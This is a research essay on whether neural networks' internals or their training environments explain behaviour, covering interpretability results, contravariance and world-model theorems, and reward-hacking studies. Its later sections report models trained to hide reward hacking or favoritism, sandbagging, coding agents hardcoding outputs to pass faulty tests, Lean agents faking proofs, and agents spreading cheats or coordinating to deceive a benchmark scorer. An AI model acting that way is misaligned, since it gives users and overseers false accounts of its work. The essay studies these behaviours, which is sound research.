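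Their evidence about language models is much weaker. In three attempts at each question, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but said that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10. Later models don't make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that a model could have unified its ways of adding, or could still have many separate ones that now cover more cases. Since their hypothesis fits either outcome, only examining the later models' internals could show which is true.

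### Changing a network from the inside

Kumar and colleagues also varied the weights of the two skull networks one at a time. In the bred network, changing certain weights altered the height of the mouth or made the skull wink, and the image was still recognizably a skull. In the trained network, changing any weight produced only meaningless distortions.

They argue that this affects later learning, because training also consists of small changes to the weights. If most small changes spoil what a network can already do, it will be hard to build on those abilities. If the network has one procedure for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics, improving the first will not improve the second. They expect the greatest trouble at the frontiers of knowledge, where examples are scarce. The single-weight experiment makes these effects on learning plausible, but a direct test would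 train both networks further, perhaps on a smiling skull, and compare how quickly they learned.

The experiment also illustrates the argument that repairing or steering a network requires knowing the causes inside it. Williams and colleagues argue that a key virtue of mechanistic explanations is that knowing which parts produce a behavior shows how one might change it. Activation steering applies this idea to language models, for example through persona vectors, which are patterns of activity associated with character traits.

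But people often repair behavior without knowing its mechanism. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake that a Gemma 3 model made about a short function. The function, randomNum(max, min), treats its first number as the size of a range, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

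This repair helps one programmer, but it leaves the weights the same, so the next person who writes "max" and "min" will probably get the same wrong answer. A lasting repair has to change the weights, but further training can do that without anyone knowing which weights matter. Langosco and colleagues improved the CoinRun agent by moving the coin in some of its training levels. Knowing the mechanism might make a repair more precise, but it isn't always necessary.

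### Where Simon's answer holds

Herbert Simon would answer these arguments by saying that inner detail matters to behavior only where it limits performance. This works well for the adding networks, since anyone who can add can predict their answers to all 3,481 pairs of numbers. The Pizza's weakness became obvious only when Zhong and colleagues removed most of the circles, much as overloading a bridge reveals a weak weld.

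Kumar and colleagues consider a similar objection, that how a network represents symmetry hardly matters if its image of a skull looks right. They answer that the representation determines what the system can learn or create next. Simon could accept this, because difficulty in learning something new is a limiting property that would show in the network's behavior once the task changed.

### A tendency that ordinary use does not show

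Simon's answer fails for a network that does everything its users ask but also has a tendency that they never trigger. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its designers did not intend, and to conceal that objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them discovered it.

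Sheshadri and colleagues turned this kind of audit into a repeatable experiment. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some versions learned from conversations that demonstrated the behavior, and others from documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each version not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

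One of the behaviors is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company, while treating everyone else normally. The investigator, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. It rarely discovered the favoritism by chatting, and none of the tools for reading or changing the model's internal activity helped.

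A different tool had the model write the user's side of conversations. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, like those in its training data. The investigator then checked how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on a version trained on documents and in 14 of 16 on a version trained on conversations.

Other users would see nothing unusual about these models, and their favoritism is not an inability to do a task. The models had adapted to their fine-tuning data, and the tendency remained in their weights even when no Anthropic researcher was present.

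An investigator doesn't have to look inside a model to explain its behavior. The fine-tuning data explain why a model has a tendency, and the most successful tool worked by getting the model to reproduce something like those data. Across all 56 models, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with chat alone and in 58 percent with the best tool that used only the model's text. Tools that used internal activity raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but made little difference or lowered success on the others. Steering the models toward honesty reduced overall success to 22.3 percent, and the steered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

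Looking only at outputs also has limits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another audit from 2025, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. They also warn that their own models may be unusually easy to inspect, because narrow fine-tuning changes only a small part of a network's representations.

### What interpretability can explain in 2026

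Researchers can now explain some calculations inside large language models. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues of how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. As part of its method, the model used a rough estimate, in which a number around 40 plus a number around 50 gives about 92.

Researchers can also identify much of what a model's internal activity is about. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks this activity down into a small number of active "features", many of which people can recognize and name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of weights. In *AuditBench*, it helped expose a model's skepticism of AI regulation. It revealed features related to regulation and criticism of government, and the investigator's successes rose from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16.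 Two tools that used only the model's text reached 15 in 16.

The features depend partly on the method. A sparse autoencoder can find more or fewer features, and broader or narrower ones, depending on its settings. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. They would judge each description by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

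Current tools for examining a model's internals do poorly when judged by whether they help predict behavior. Karvonen and colleagues collected unexpected behaviors in models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts. They edited the prompts to see which edits changed the behavior, then asked another language model to predict the results from the original conversation. Its predictions did not improve when it could also use a sparse autoencoder or either of two tools that describe internal activity in words. The tools usually detected both the edited detail and the behavior, but almost never connected the two. One tool's output included the causal link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behavior.

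Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and other methods that intervene on a network, because using them could come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Their finding therefore applies to tools that only read a network's activity. Researchers usually intervene on a network to establish that a part of it causes a behavior, so a causal account of these behaviors may still be possible. Such accounts remain incomplete for large models, and Barez and colleagues warn that a partial or incorrect one can create false confidence.

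## The view that a hard enough task fixes the internals too

Herbert Simon thought that explanations could often leave out a system's insides, because systems with very different insides can achieve the same goals. One of his examples is a weight on a spring and an electrical circuit. When friction slows the weight and resistance weakens the current, both systems obey an equation of the same form, so an engineer can study either one to learn how the other behaves.

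Some researchers argue that a network's internals have less freedom to vary as the task gets harder. If they are right, explaining a network by its task doesn't really conflict with explaining it by its mechanism, since anyone who understood the task well enough could work out much of the mechanism.

### Fewer solutions to harder tasks

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins made this argument to account for a surprising finding about vision. Researchers had trained networks to sort photographs into a thousand categories, then compared the networks' activity with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. Different layers predicted the responses of neurons in different areas better than any earlier model, although nobody had trained the networks on recordings. Cao and Yamins (2021) point out in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that models that were given the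 right category of every picture predicted the responses less well. Having the right answers apparently mattered less than having to get them from the pixels. Part of the match was built in, because the networks had about as many layers as the visual pathway has areas, but untrained networks did not match nearly as well.

Cao and Yamins explain the finding with their contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer networks can solve it, and the more likely any two solutions are to be similar. Many networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a gray background, but far fewer could recognize a thousand kinds of object in real photographs. Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B, so A can't have more solutions than B, and they call the principle a tautology.

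The tautology covers only the number of solutions, not their similarity. Suppose ten networks solve an easy task, and nine are nearly alike. If a harder task rules out eight of those nine, the remaining two have little in common. The definition also can't rank tasks such as chess and translation, where a solution to one is no use for the other. Cao and Yamins treat the principle as a heuristic. They accept that some tasks have several dissimilar solutions, and that two animals may share a structure because of their ancestry rather than because their way of life requires it.

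### Two claims about capable systems

Contravariance and Simon's ant hypothesis are easy to confuse because both concern systems that are good at their tasks. Simon claimed that the internals of such a system show less in its behavior, while Cao and Yamins claim that the task does more to determine what those internals are like.

Clocks show how both claims can be true. An ordinary clock may use a pendulum, a spring or a quartz crystal, and each type has its own errors. A simple pendulum clock runs slow in a hot room because its rod gets longer. Clocks that lose less than a second in a hundred million years agree so closely that you can learn almost nothing about their insides from their readings. But all such clocks built so far use the vibrations of atoms, so someone who knows only the required accuracy can guess the mechanism.

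Simon argued that a perfect actor's behavior reveals only what its environment required. This holds only if actors with different internals could meet those requirements. If there is only one way to meet a requirement, knowing the requirement also tells us about the actor's internals. But good performance alone doesn't show that there is only one way, so that has to be shown separately.

Simon also observed that almost all computers had a processor, a memory, and devices for input and output, and he thought the human nervous system had similar features. Since a computer's behavior depends so little on its materials, a task might determine how a system is organized but not what it is made of.

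### Matching the units of two networks

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned the principle into theorems. In the simplest networks they consider, each unit computes *z*, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and outputs max(*z*, 0). This function, called ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Yamins and Nayebi distinguish two ways in which a layer of one network can resemble a layer of another:

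- Under weak alignment, a single linear formula (with added constants) converts the *z* values of one layer into those of the other for every input in the task, without losing information.
- Under strong alignment, each unit has its own counterpart in the other network, whose *z* value is the same apart from a constant factor.

Suppose one network has two units with values *z*₁ and *z*₂, and another has two units with values *z*₁ + *z*₂ and *z*₁ − *z*₂. These layers are weakly aligned because adding and subtracting converts one pair of values into the other, but they are not strongly aligned because no unit in one network matches a unit in the other.

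Yamins and Nayebi proved that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every unit the task uses in the earlier layer of one network has a counterpart in the other. A task uses a unit if some inputs make its *z* positive, others make it negative, and the next layer depends on its output. The proof also requires that no two such units switch on at the same place.

The proof depends on where the graphs bend. A unit's output is flat while *z* is negative and rises once *z* is positive, so its graph bends at zero. In the first network of the example, the next layer's activity bends where *z*₁ = 0 and where *z*₂ = 0. In the other network, it bends where *z*₁ = −*z*₂ and where *z*₁ = *z*₂. A linear formula can stretch and mix these graphs, but it can't move a bend, so the next layers can't be weakly aligned. In general, if the next layers of two networks are weakly aligned, their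 bends must be in the same places, and two units that bend in the same place have proportional values.

One measure of a task's difficulty is *m*, the smallest number of used units in that layer that lets a network of a given overall design reach a given loss. Suppose the task is to output *x* for inputs between −1 and 1. One network might compute ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) and another ReLU(*x* + 2) − 2. Both are correct, although their units have nothing in common. The graph is a straight line, so no unit has to bend within that range, and *m* is zero. If the task is to output |*x*|, the graph bends at zero, so every solution needs a unit that bends there, and *m* is 1.

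If *d* is the width of the layer, meaning its number of units, then

share of units with a counterpart ≥ *m* / *d*

With *m* = 80, at least 80 percent of the units in a layer of 100 must have counterparts, but the minimum is only 8 percent in a layer of 1,000. The larger layer might use 600 units, all of which would have counterparts if the other conditions held, but the difficulty of the task guarantees only 80.

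Real networks are never exactly weakly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also proved an approximate version, in which the guaranteed share falls by an amount that grows with the square of the mismatch. This reduction also depends on a constant that they have not calculated for any real architecture, so it is unclear how close two real networks have to be. The theorem assumes weak alignment, so it can't explain why two separately trained networks would resemble each other at all.

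### From the output back through the layers

To explain that, Yamins and Nayebi proved what they call a zippering theorem, which assumes weak alignment only at the last layer. The name comes from a pattern observed in image classifiers trained from different random starts. The networks are close to weakly aligned before each ReLU step, less aligned after it, and closely aligned again at the next layer, like the two sides of a zipper separating and rejoining.

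The proof works backward from the output. The last layer's activity is a constant plus a weighted sum of the outputs of the units before it. If two networks have the same activity in the last layer, their two sums compute the same function. Yamins and Nayebi show that if the layers are minimal, which roughly means that they have no redundant units, the two sums almost always contain the same terms, so the units in the layer before have counterparts in the other network. The same argument then applies to that layer and the one before it, and so on toward the input.

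The word "almost" allows for networks in which some layers undo the work of others. For example, a network could compute ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*), which equals *x*, and still match the outputs of a network without this detour. Minimality excludes most such cases, and the rest occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights, so they would never occur if training chose weights evenly from that space. But training favors some weights over others. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it could favor these exceptions, though they see no reason to expect it.

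Of all these results, the zippering theorem comes closest to showing that a task fixes a network's insides. Its condition on the last layer is stricter than equal success, however. Two classifiers can label every photograph identically and still give the labels different scores. Small differences at the end can also become large ones further back. The approximate version of the theorem is

share of units with a counterpart ≥ 1 − *e*² × (product of the *L*² values) / ((1 − θ)² × *d*)

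Here *e* is the mismatch at the last layer, and θ is how closely two units must agree to count as counterparts, with 1 for perfect agreement. Each *L* limits how much the mismatch can grow from one layer to the layer before it. As an invented example, suppose *e* is 0.05, θ is 0.9, *d* is 100 and every *L* is 2. The theorem then guarantees counterparts for 99 percent of the units one layer back, 84 percent three layers back and 36 percent four layers back, but it gives no guarantee five layers back.

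Transformers need separate treatment because each layer adds its results to a running total, called the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi find that weak alignment spreads backward through the residual stream, but the individual numbers in it need not have counterparts. The counterparts should be in the attention heads and the nonlinear units, so comparing only the residual streams could miss them.

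### World models in capable agents

An older line of work asks whether a system that controls its surroundings must contain a model of them. The best-known attempt to prove that it must is Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller always responds to the same state with the same action. A controller that took one fixed action in every state would meet this condition, but nobody would say it had learned how its surroundings work.

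Richens and colleagues proved a result that excludes such trivial cases. Their environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of those probabilities. The agent's goals are sequences of up to *n* steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Then someone who knows only which actions the agent chooses can calculate each probability *P* with an error of at most

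√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table applies this to a transition with a probability of 0.5.

| Longest goal, *n* | Success compared with the best agent, 1 − δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 90% | 0.24 |
| 101 | 90% | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 90% | 0.02 |
| 1,001 | 10% | 0.07 |

So even an agent that usually fails must have quite accurate information about its environment, provided it can sometimes manage very long goals.

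The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. For example, a door might open on 30 percent of attempts. Before trying it 100 times, the agent must commit to one of two outcomes: the door opens at most *k* times, or it opens more than *k* times. A perfect agent will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 29 or less and "at most *k*" when *k* is 30 or more, so the switching point reveals the probability. A less reliable agent may switch at a slightly different point, which makes the estimate less accurate.

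The result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues constructed one that makes the best choice whatever the value of a given transition probability, so that probability can't be inferred from its choices. They also tried a simplified version of their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

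The theorem applies to any agent that succeeds often enough, regardless of how it works. A huge table listing a good action for every goal and situation would meet its condition as well as a neural network would, and the method would recover the same probabilities from both. The theorem therefore determines what information a capable agent must have, but not how the agent stores it. Richens and colleagues also say that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model, for example to plan. Simon might have felt vindicated, because what we learn by watching the expert is how the environment works.

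### Which distinctions an agent must remember

Richens and colleagues assumed that an agent does well on every goal and sees everything relevant. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) relaxed both assumptions by proving selection theorems. A selection theorem shows that any system that performs well enough on a family of tasks must have a certain internal structure. Nayebi's agents need to do well only on average, may choose at random, and may see only part of their surroundings.

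The proofs reduce prediction to yes-or-no bets on what will happen after certain actions. An agent's regret is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance. If the better answer wins with probability ½ + μ, and the agent gives the worse answer with probability *w*, then

regret = *w* × 4μ / (1 + 2μ)

For an event with a 90 percent chance, μ is 0.4 and the regret is 0.89*w*, so an agent with a regret of 0.05 must give the wrong answer less than 6 percent of the time. For an event with a 51 percent chance, an agent that was always wrong would have a regret of only 0.04. Good performance requires an agent to get the clear cases right but hardly constrains its answers when both outcomes are about equally likely.

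Nayebi uses this to show when an agent needs memory. Suppose a robot can arrive at either of two doors that look the same, and it can tell them apart only by the route it took. One door opens 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. If the robot's memory is in the same state after both routes, it has to bet the same way at both doors, and its average regret is 0.44 however it bets. Any robot with lower average regret must have remembered something about its route.

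These bets don't force an agent to know exact probabilities, because it should bet the same way on a 60 percent chance as on a 90 percent chance. To recover the probability, one can offer the agent a choice between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds, then vary the odds until it switches. Nayebi concludes that "necessity is task-relative", since no theorem can show that an agent must make a distinction that none of its goals test.

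One selection theorem directly concerns whether two agents become alike inside. As their regret approaches zero, each agent's memory can be translated into the other's, provided that neither memory contains distinctions the bets don't require. Low regret guarantees that each agent makes all the necessary distinctions, and the condition rules out any others, so the two must make the same ones. The translation can be an arbitrary relabeling, so two agents could satisfy the theorem and still arrange the same information in completely different patterns of activity.

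Nayebi also derives what the paper calls informational modularity. If the tests fall into separate groups, a good agent's memory must keep the distinctions that matter for each group. Despite the name, the proof doesn't show that the agent stores each group's distinctions in a different part.

### A pattern predicted before anyone looked

In at least one experiment, researchers used the training data to predict how a network's internal activity would be arranged, and then found that arrangement. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random among a few hidden states and produces a symbol at each move. The network sees only the symbols, so the best it can do is work out how probable each hidden state is. These probabilities are its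 belief state.

One example is a sequence that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random binary digit. Someone who starts reading in the middle considers all three positions in the cycle equally likely. If the first symbol they see is 1, it is the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and the random digit with probability 1/3. If the next symbol is 0, it is equally likely to be the random digit or the fixed 0, so the symbol after it is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

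After the sequence 01, the observer knows that the next symbol is the random one, so 0 and 1 are again equally likely. The two belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Even a network trained to predict one symbol at a time benefits from distinguishing them, because mixing them up would make its predictions worse a few symbols later.

With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about the hidden state. For one process, the belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues calculated this fractal from the process, then looked for a linear formula that would turn the 64 numbers in the network's last layer into points in the triangle. The resulting points formed the fractal, which became clearer during training. It also appeared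 when they fitted the formula to 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, every point landed at the center of the triangle, so the formula had not just forced the activity into the expected shape.

Another process produces two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between belief states explained 95 percent of the variance in the distances between the network's representations of them, while differences in next-symbol predictions explained 31 percent. The pattern was spread across the layers, and no single layer contained all of it.

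This is good evidence that internal structure, as well as outputs, can be predicted from training data. But the task did not make this structure inevitable. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the process with 36 belief states perfectly without representing them in this linear way. The task required the information, but something about training led the networks to arrange it so simply, so the learner's inductive bias is part of the explanation.

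The processes were also tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For ordinary language, the belief states would have far more dimensions than the network has room for, so the network could represent them only in a compressed form that the theory doesn't yet predict. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the networks use the pattern to make predictions.

### Networks with more units than they need

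The arguments that two networks must be alike inside all depend in some way on the networks having little spare capacity. Cao and Yamins say their approach probably works best when a network is only just large enough for its task. The *m*/*d* bound weakens as layers get wider, the zippering theorem assumes that there are no redundant units, and Nayebi's convergence result excludes unnecessary distinctions. But engineers often make networks larger than the training data require.

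Some kinds of surplus do little harm. If a layer contains ten copies of each of 80 necessary units, the bound falls to 10 percent because the layer has 800 units, but the copies add no new mechanism. They can still mislead researchers. Yamins and Nayebi show that unequal numbers of copies can make two networks with the same distinct units look very different on common similarity measures.

Surplus causes more trouble when it lets different units produce the same result, as in the two ways of outputting *x*. The networks Kumar and colleagues compared draw nearly the same skull but have very different internals, so at least one of the zippering theorem's conditions must fail for them. Networks can also become alike for reasons other than difficulty. Adding on a clock face is easy, yet networks that learn it turn out to be very similar. Their shared architecture and learning rule may explain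 this better than the task does.

Yamins and Nayebi reply that a network can have many weights without having many unnecessary units. Two adjacent layers of 100 units each have 10,000 weights between them, but the bound depends on the 100 units in a layer. They suggest that *m*/*d* is often moderate or high in practice. One of their reasons is that the layers of image classifiers are not very wide compared with the variety of things in photographs. Another is that language models keep improving as they get larger, so the additional units must be useful.

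The argument from larger models rests on experiments that compare only the networks that training found with limited data and computing power. A narrower network might do just as well with weights that training never reaches. The argument would be strong if it concerned the best possible networks. If no layer of 1,000 units could reach the loss that a layer of 2,000 reaches, *m* would be above 1,000 and at least half of the 2,000 units would have counterparts.

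Yamins and Nayebi have not measured *m*/*d* for any network. They propose doing so by removing units or by retraining networks with narrower layers. Every smaller network that succeeds puts an upper limit on *m*, but these experiments can't show that *m* is high, because another narrow network might succeed where one failed. To guarantee that two real networks share most of their units, someone would have to prove that no narrower layer could perform the task.

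## Whether the outer environment is the training data, the prompt or the deployment setting

The theorems about hard tasks and the predictions about ciphers both treat the data that shaped a network's weights as its environment. Simon's two best-known examples involve a past environment and a present one. The Arctic animal is white because its ancestors lived in snow, while the ant turns because there is a pebble in front of it. The difference hardly matters for most animals, since they live in roughly the same surroundings as their ancestors. It matters more for a language model, which answers prompts that nobody had written when it was trained, often inside software that its makers have never seen.

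The outer environment of a language model could be the training data it adapted to, the prompt it is responding to, or the deployment setting where its actions take effect. The deployment setting consists of the tools, other agents and monitoring around the model.

### One failing test in three environments

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, a language model that can read files and run programs, to fix a failing software test. The program is correct, but the test expects 12 when the right answer is 11. The agent can report the mistake, or it can add a line to the program that returns 12 for that input. The test would then pass, but the program would return a wrong answer.

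If the training data are the environment, we should ask what earned a reward in training. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that developers who use reinforcement learning have to design tasks carefully to prevent reward hacking. If writing special cases often earned an agent a reward in training, it may well write one now. On this reading, differently trained models should respond differently to the same request.

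If the prompt is the outer environment, its wording matters more, and the same model should behave differently when only the prompt changes. "Make the tests pass" can lead to a different answer from "find out why this test fails", and including a file already full of special cases can change the answer again.

On the deployment reading, the outer environment includes what happens after the agent acts. If an automatic check is the only review, the bad line becomes part of the program once it passes, and the next agent to open the file will find it there as approved work. This reading predicts that cheating will depend on who checks the code and who reads it afterwards.

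The deployment setting can affect a model's next action only by changing its input. A monitor that produces no text for the model to read can block an action but can't influence the model's choice of action, unless the model learned during training to expect monitors. In Simon's example of the ant on the beach, the setting corresponds to the whole beach and the prompt to the small part the ant can sense. The setting is still worth studying separately because it determines which prompts the model will receive.

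### Whether the weights belong outside

Simon counted a person's memories as part of the outer environment. If a network's weights are its memory, they belong to the outer environment too, and only the architecture and the learning rule belong to the inner one.

This classification would make the ant hypothesis almost obviously true, because a transformer's architecture and learning rule fit into a short program, while its weights can number in the billions. It also suits some explanations. If we ask why a model can give one public figure's birthday but not another's, the answer is a fact about the web and has little to do with transformers.

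Simon describes human memory as a store that a separate processor consults. He could list the processor's limits because they stay the same whatever the store contains. A transformer has no such division, because the weights that hold a fact also carry out the steps that retrieve and use it. The architecture alone can't serve as the processor, because it can't respond to a prompt without the weights. The learning rule can't either, because it normally stops running before anyone uses the model.

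The weights also depend on things other than the training data, such as the random seed, which would be odd to call part of the outer environment. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seeds, and the copies often disagreed about unusual pictures.

It seems better to treat trained weights as inner structure that the environment helped to form. Researchers can find out how much the environment contributed by varying the data while keeping the architecture and learning rule fixed.

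### Simple rules that produce complex data

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, did this with elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that a fixed rule rewrites repeatedly. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbors. These three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. Under Rule 110, a cell becomes 0 if all three cells are equal or if only the left one is 1, and becomes 1 otherwise. Some rules soon produce a uniform row, some repeat, and some look random. A few, including Rule 110, produce intricate patterns that are structured but hard to predict.

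The researchers trained separate networks, all with the GPT-2 design, on data from different rules. Each network saw 60 successive rows of 100 cells and learned to predict a later row. They then froze the main layers and trained only new input and output layers on unrelated tasks. In one, the network continued a sequence of shapes that changed color, rotated and moved. In another, it predicted moves from strong players' chess games.

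Networks trained on more complex rows learned the shape puzzles faster and predicted chess moves better. Those trained on the intricate rules did best at chess, while those trained on some of the random-looking rules did poorly on chess and on the harder puzzles. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a "sweet spot" between order and chaos. Nearly all the networks eventually reached high accuracy on the puzzles, so the data mainly affected how quickly they learned them.

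This supports treating the training data as the environment, since networks with the same design and objective acquired different abilities from different data. It also shows that "the complexity of the environment" is ambiguous, because it could refer to the rules or to the rows they produce. The rules are all eight bits long, so they are equally complex by that measure, but their rows differ in complexity. Similarly, wind and waves can follow simple laws and still leave a complicated beach.

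The results fit less well with the idea that weights merely record the environment. Every network could have succeeded by learning the eight bits and applying them to the latest row. But networks trained on more complex data gave more attention to the previous ten rows (the correlation was 0.66), which suggests they had learned something more elaborate. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because the networks had far more weights than they needed, which is a fact about the inner environment. The evidence is indirect, though, because attention shows which rows a network drew on but not what it did with them.

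### What the prompt selects

A model with fixed weights can still give different answers to different prompts. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace this ability to the documents used in pretraining. Most documents keep to one subject and style, so a model predicts the next word better if it infers the document's subject and style. They argue that a model handles a prompt with several examples in the same way, by inferring what the examples have in common and continuing accordingly. To test this, they trained transformers and LSTMs on artificial documents that each had a hidden theme, and both could learn from examples in a prompt. Larger models did this better than smaller ones even when their pretraining loss was the same.

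For the failing test, the model would in effect infer what kind of project it is working on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of the projects in its training data are careless, and that programmers write a special case for a faulty test 60 percent of the time in careless projects and 2 percent of the time in careful ones. Without further evidence, the model would give a special case a probability of about 5 percent. If the prompt contains one special case, the probability that the project is careless rises to 61 percent, and the probability of another special case rises to 38 percent. If the prompt contains two, the probability of another is 59 percent.

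The training data supply the 5, 60 and 2 percent in this calculation, and the prompt supplies the number of special cases. So the two readings are compatible, and each explains a different part of the answer. Researchers disagree about whether language models behave like this. *AutoElicit* (2024) mentions arguments that their in-context learning is not Bayesian.

In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds gave a related account, in which chatbots are role players. The prompt sets up a character, and the model continues the conversation as such a character would, drawing on the many characters in its training text. They used the game of twenty questions to show how this differs from ordinary acting. A person who has chosen an object sticks to it, but a model may never have had a fixed object, so if the user replays the final turn several times, it can name a different one each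 time, all consistent with its earlier answers. The prompt narrows down the possible characters without selecting one. If this is right, an agent that writes special cases should also show other habits of careless programmers, such as misleading comments.

*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* describes how language models solve tasks as context-directed extrapolation. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a language model answers 12. In ordinary text the most common continuation is almost certainly 11, but the examples direct the model to add one to the sum. Models that have only been pretrained need such examples, while models fine-tuned to follow instructions can often find the relevant pattern from a plain request. The paper also concludes that language models lack advanced reasoning, but it relies on the failures of GPT-4 and older models, which are poor evidence about the models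 of late 2026.

Changing only the prompt can greatly reduce cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Models cheated in 33.0 percent of runs without a warning and in 8.5 percent with the strictest warning, which included a list of forbidden behaviors and a statement that cheating meant automatic failure. But a warning increased cheating in four models, so the same words can evidently have opposite effects on models with different weights.

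### When other agents write the prompt

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran a version of the failing-test problem with groups of agents. One visible test in each problem expected a wrong value, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid instructed the agents not to use special cases, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

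When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Agents in teams could open a file that showed their teammates' earlier code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the file's influence, because live teammates had written the entries, and a problem that led one agent to cheat would probably lead others to cheat anyway.

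Vaid avoided this difficulty in another experiment by setting the number of accepted cheats in the file:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The weights were the same in every column, so the change must come from the file. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may act as permission, and that it also shows agents a method that works. There is evidence for both. When the file recorded that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent, although the code was still there to copy. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

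All of this reached the agents as text, so it could be called an effect of the prompt, and the rise after a single example resembles the Bayesian calculation. A list of prompts would still leave out where the text came from. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent. Predicting this spread requires knowing which agents read whose work, because each agent's outer environment includes other agents' code, which keeps changing. The problem also mattered, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second one.

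The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case in an experiment at Google DeepMind. The agents were proving theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. One agent discovered that it could make an unproven statement trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques.

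Outside controlled experiments, it is harder to tell whether a setting makes agents cheat or attracts agents that would have cheated anyway. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's scorer. But as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat.

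Some models seem not to be influenced at all. In Vaid's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved test hack in a code repository and ran Anthropic's coding agent on it 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the hack. Mawer attributes the difference from Vaid's 94 percent to the setting, because the repository had no rule that rewarded the hack, but the choice of model could explain it just as well.

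### Different models in the same scenarios

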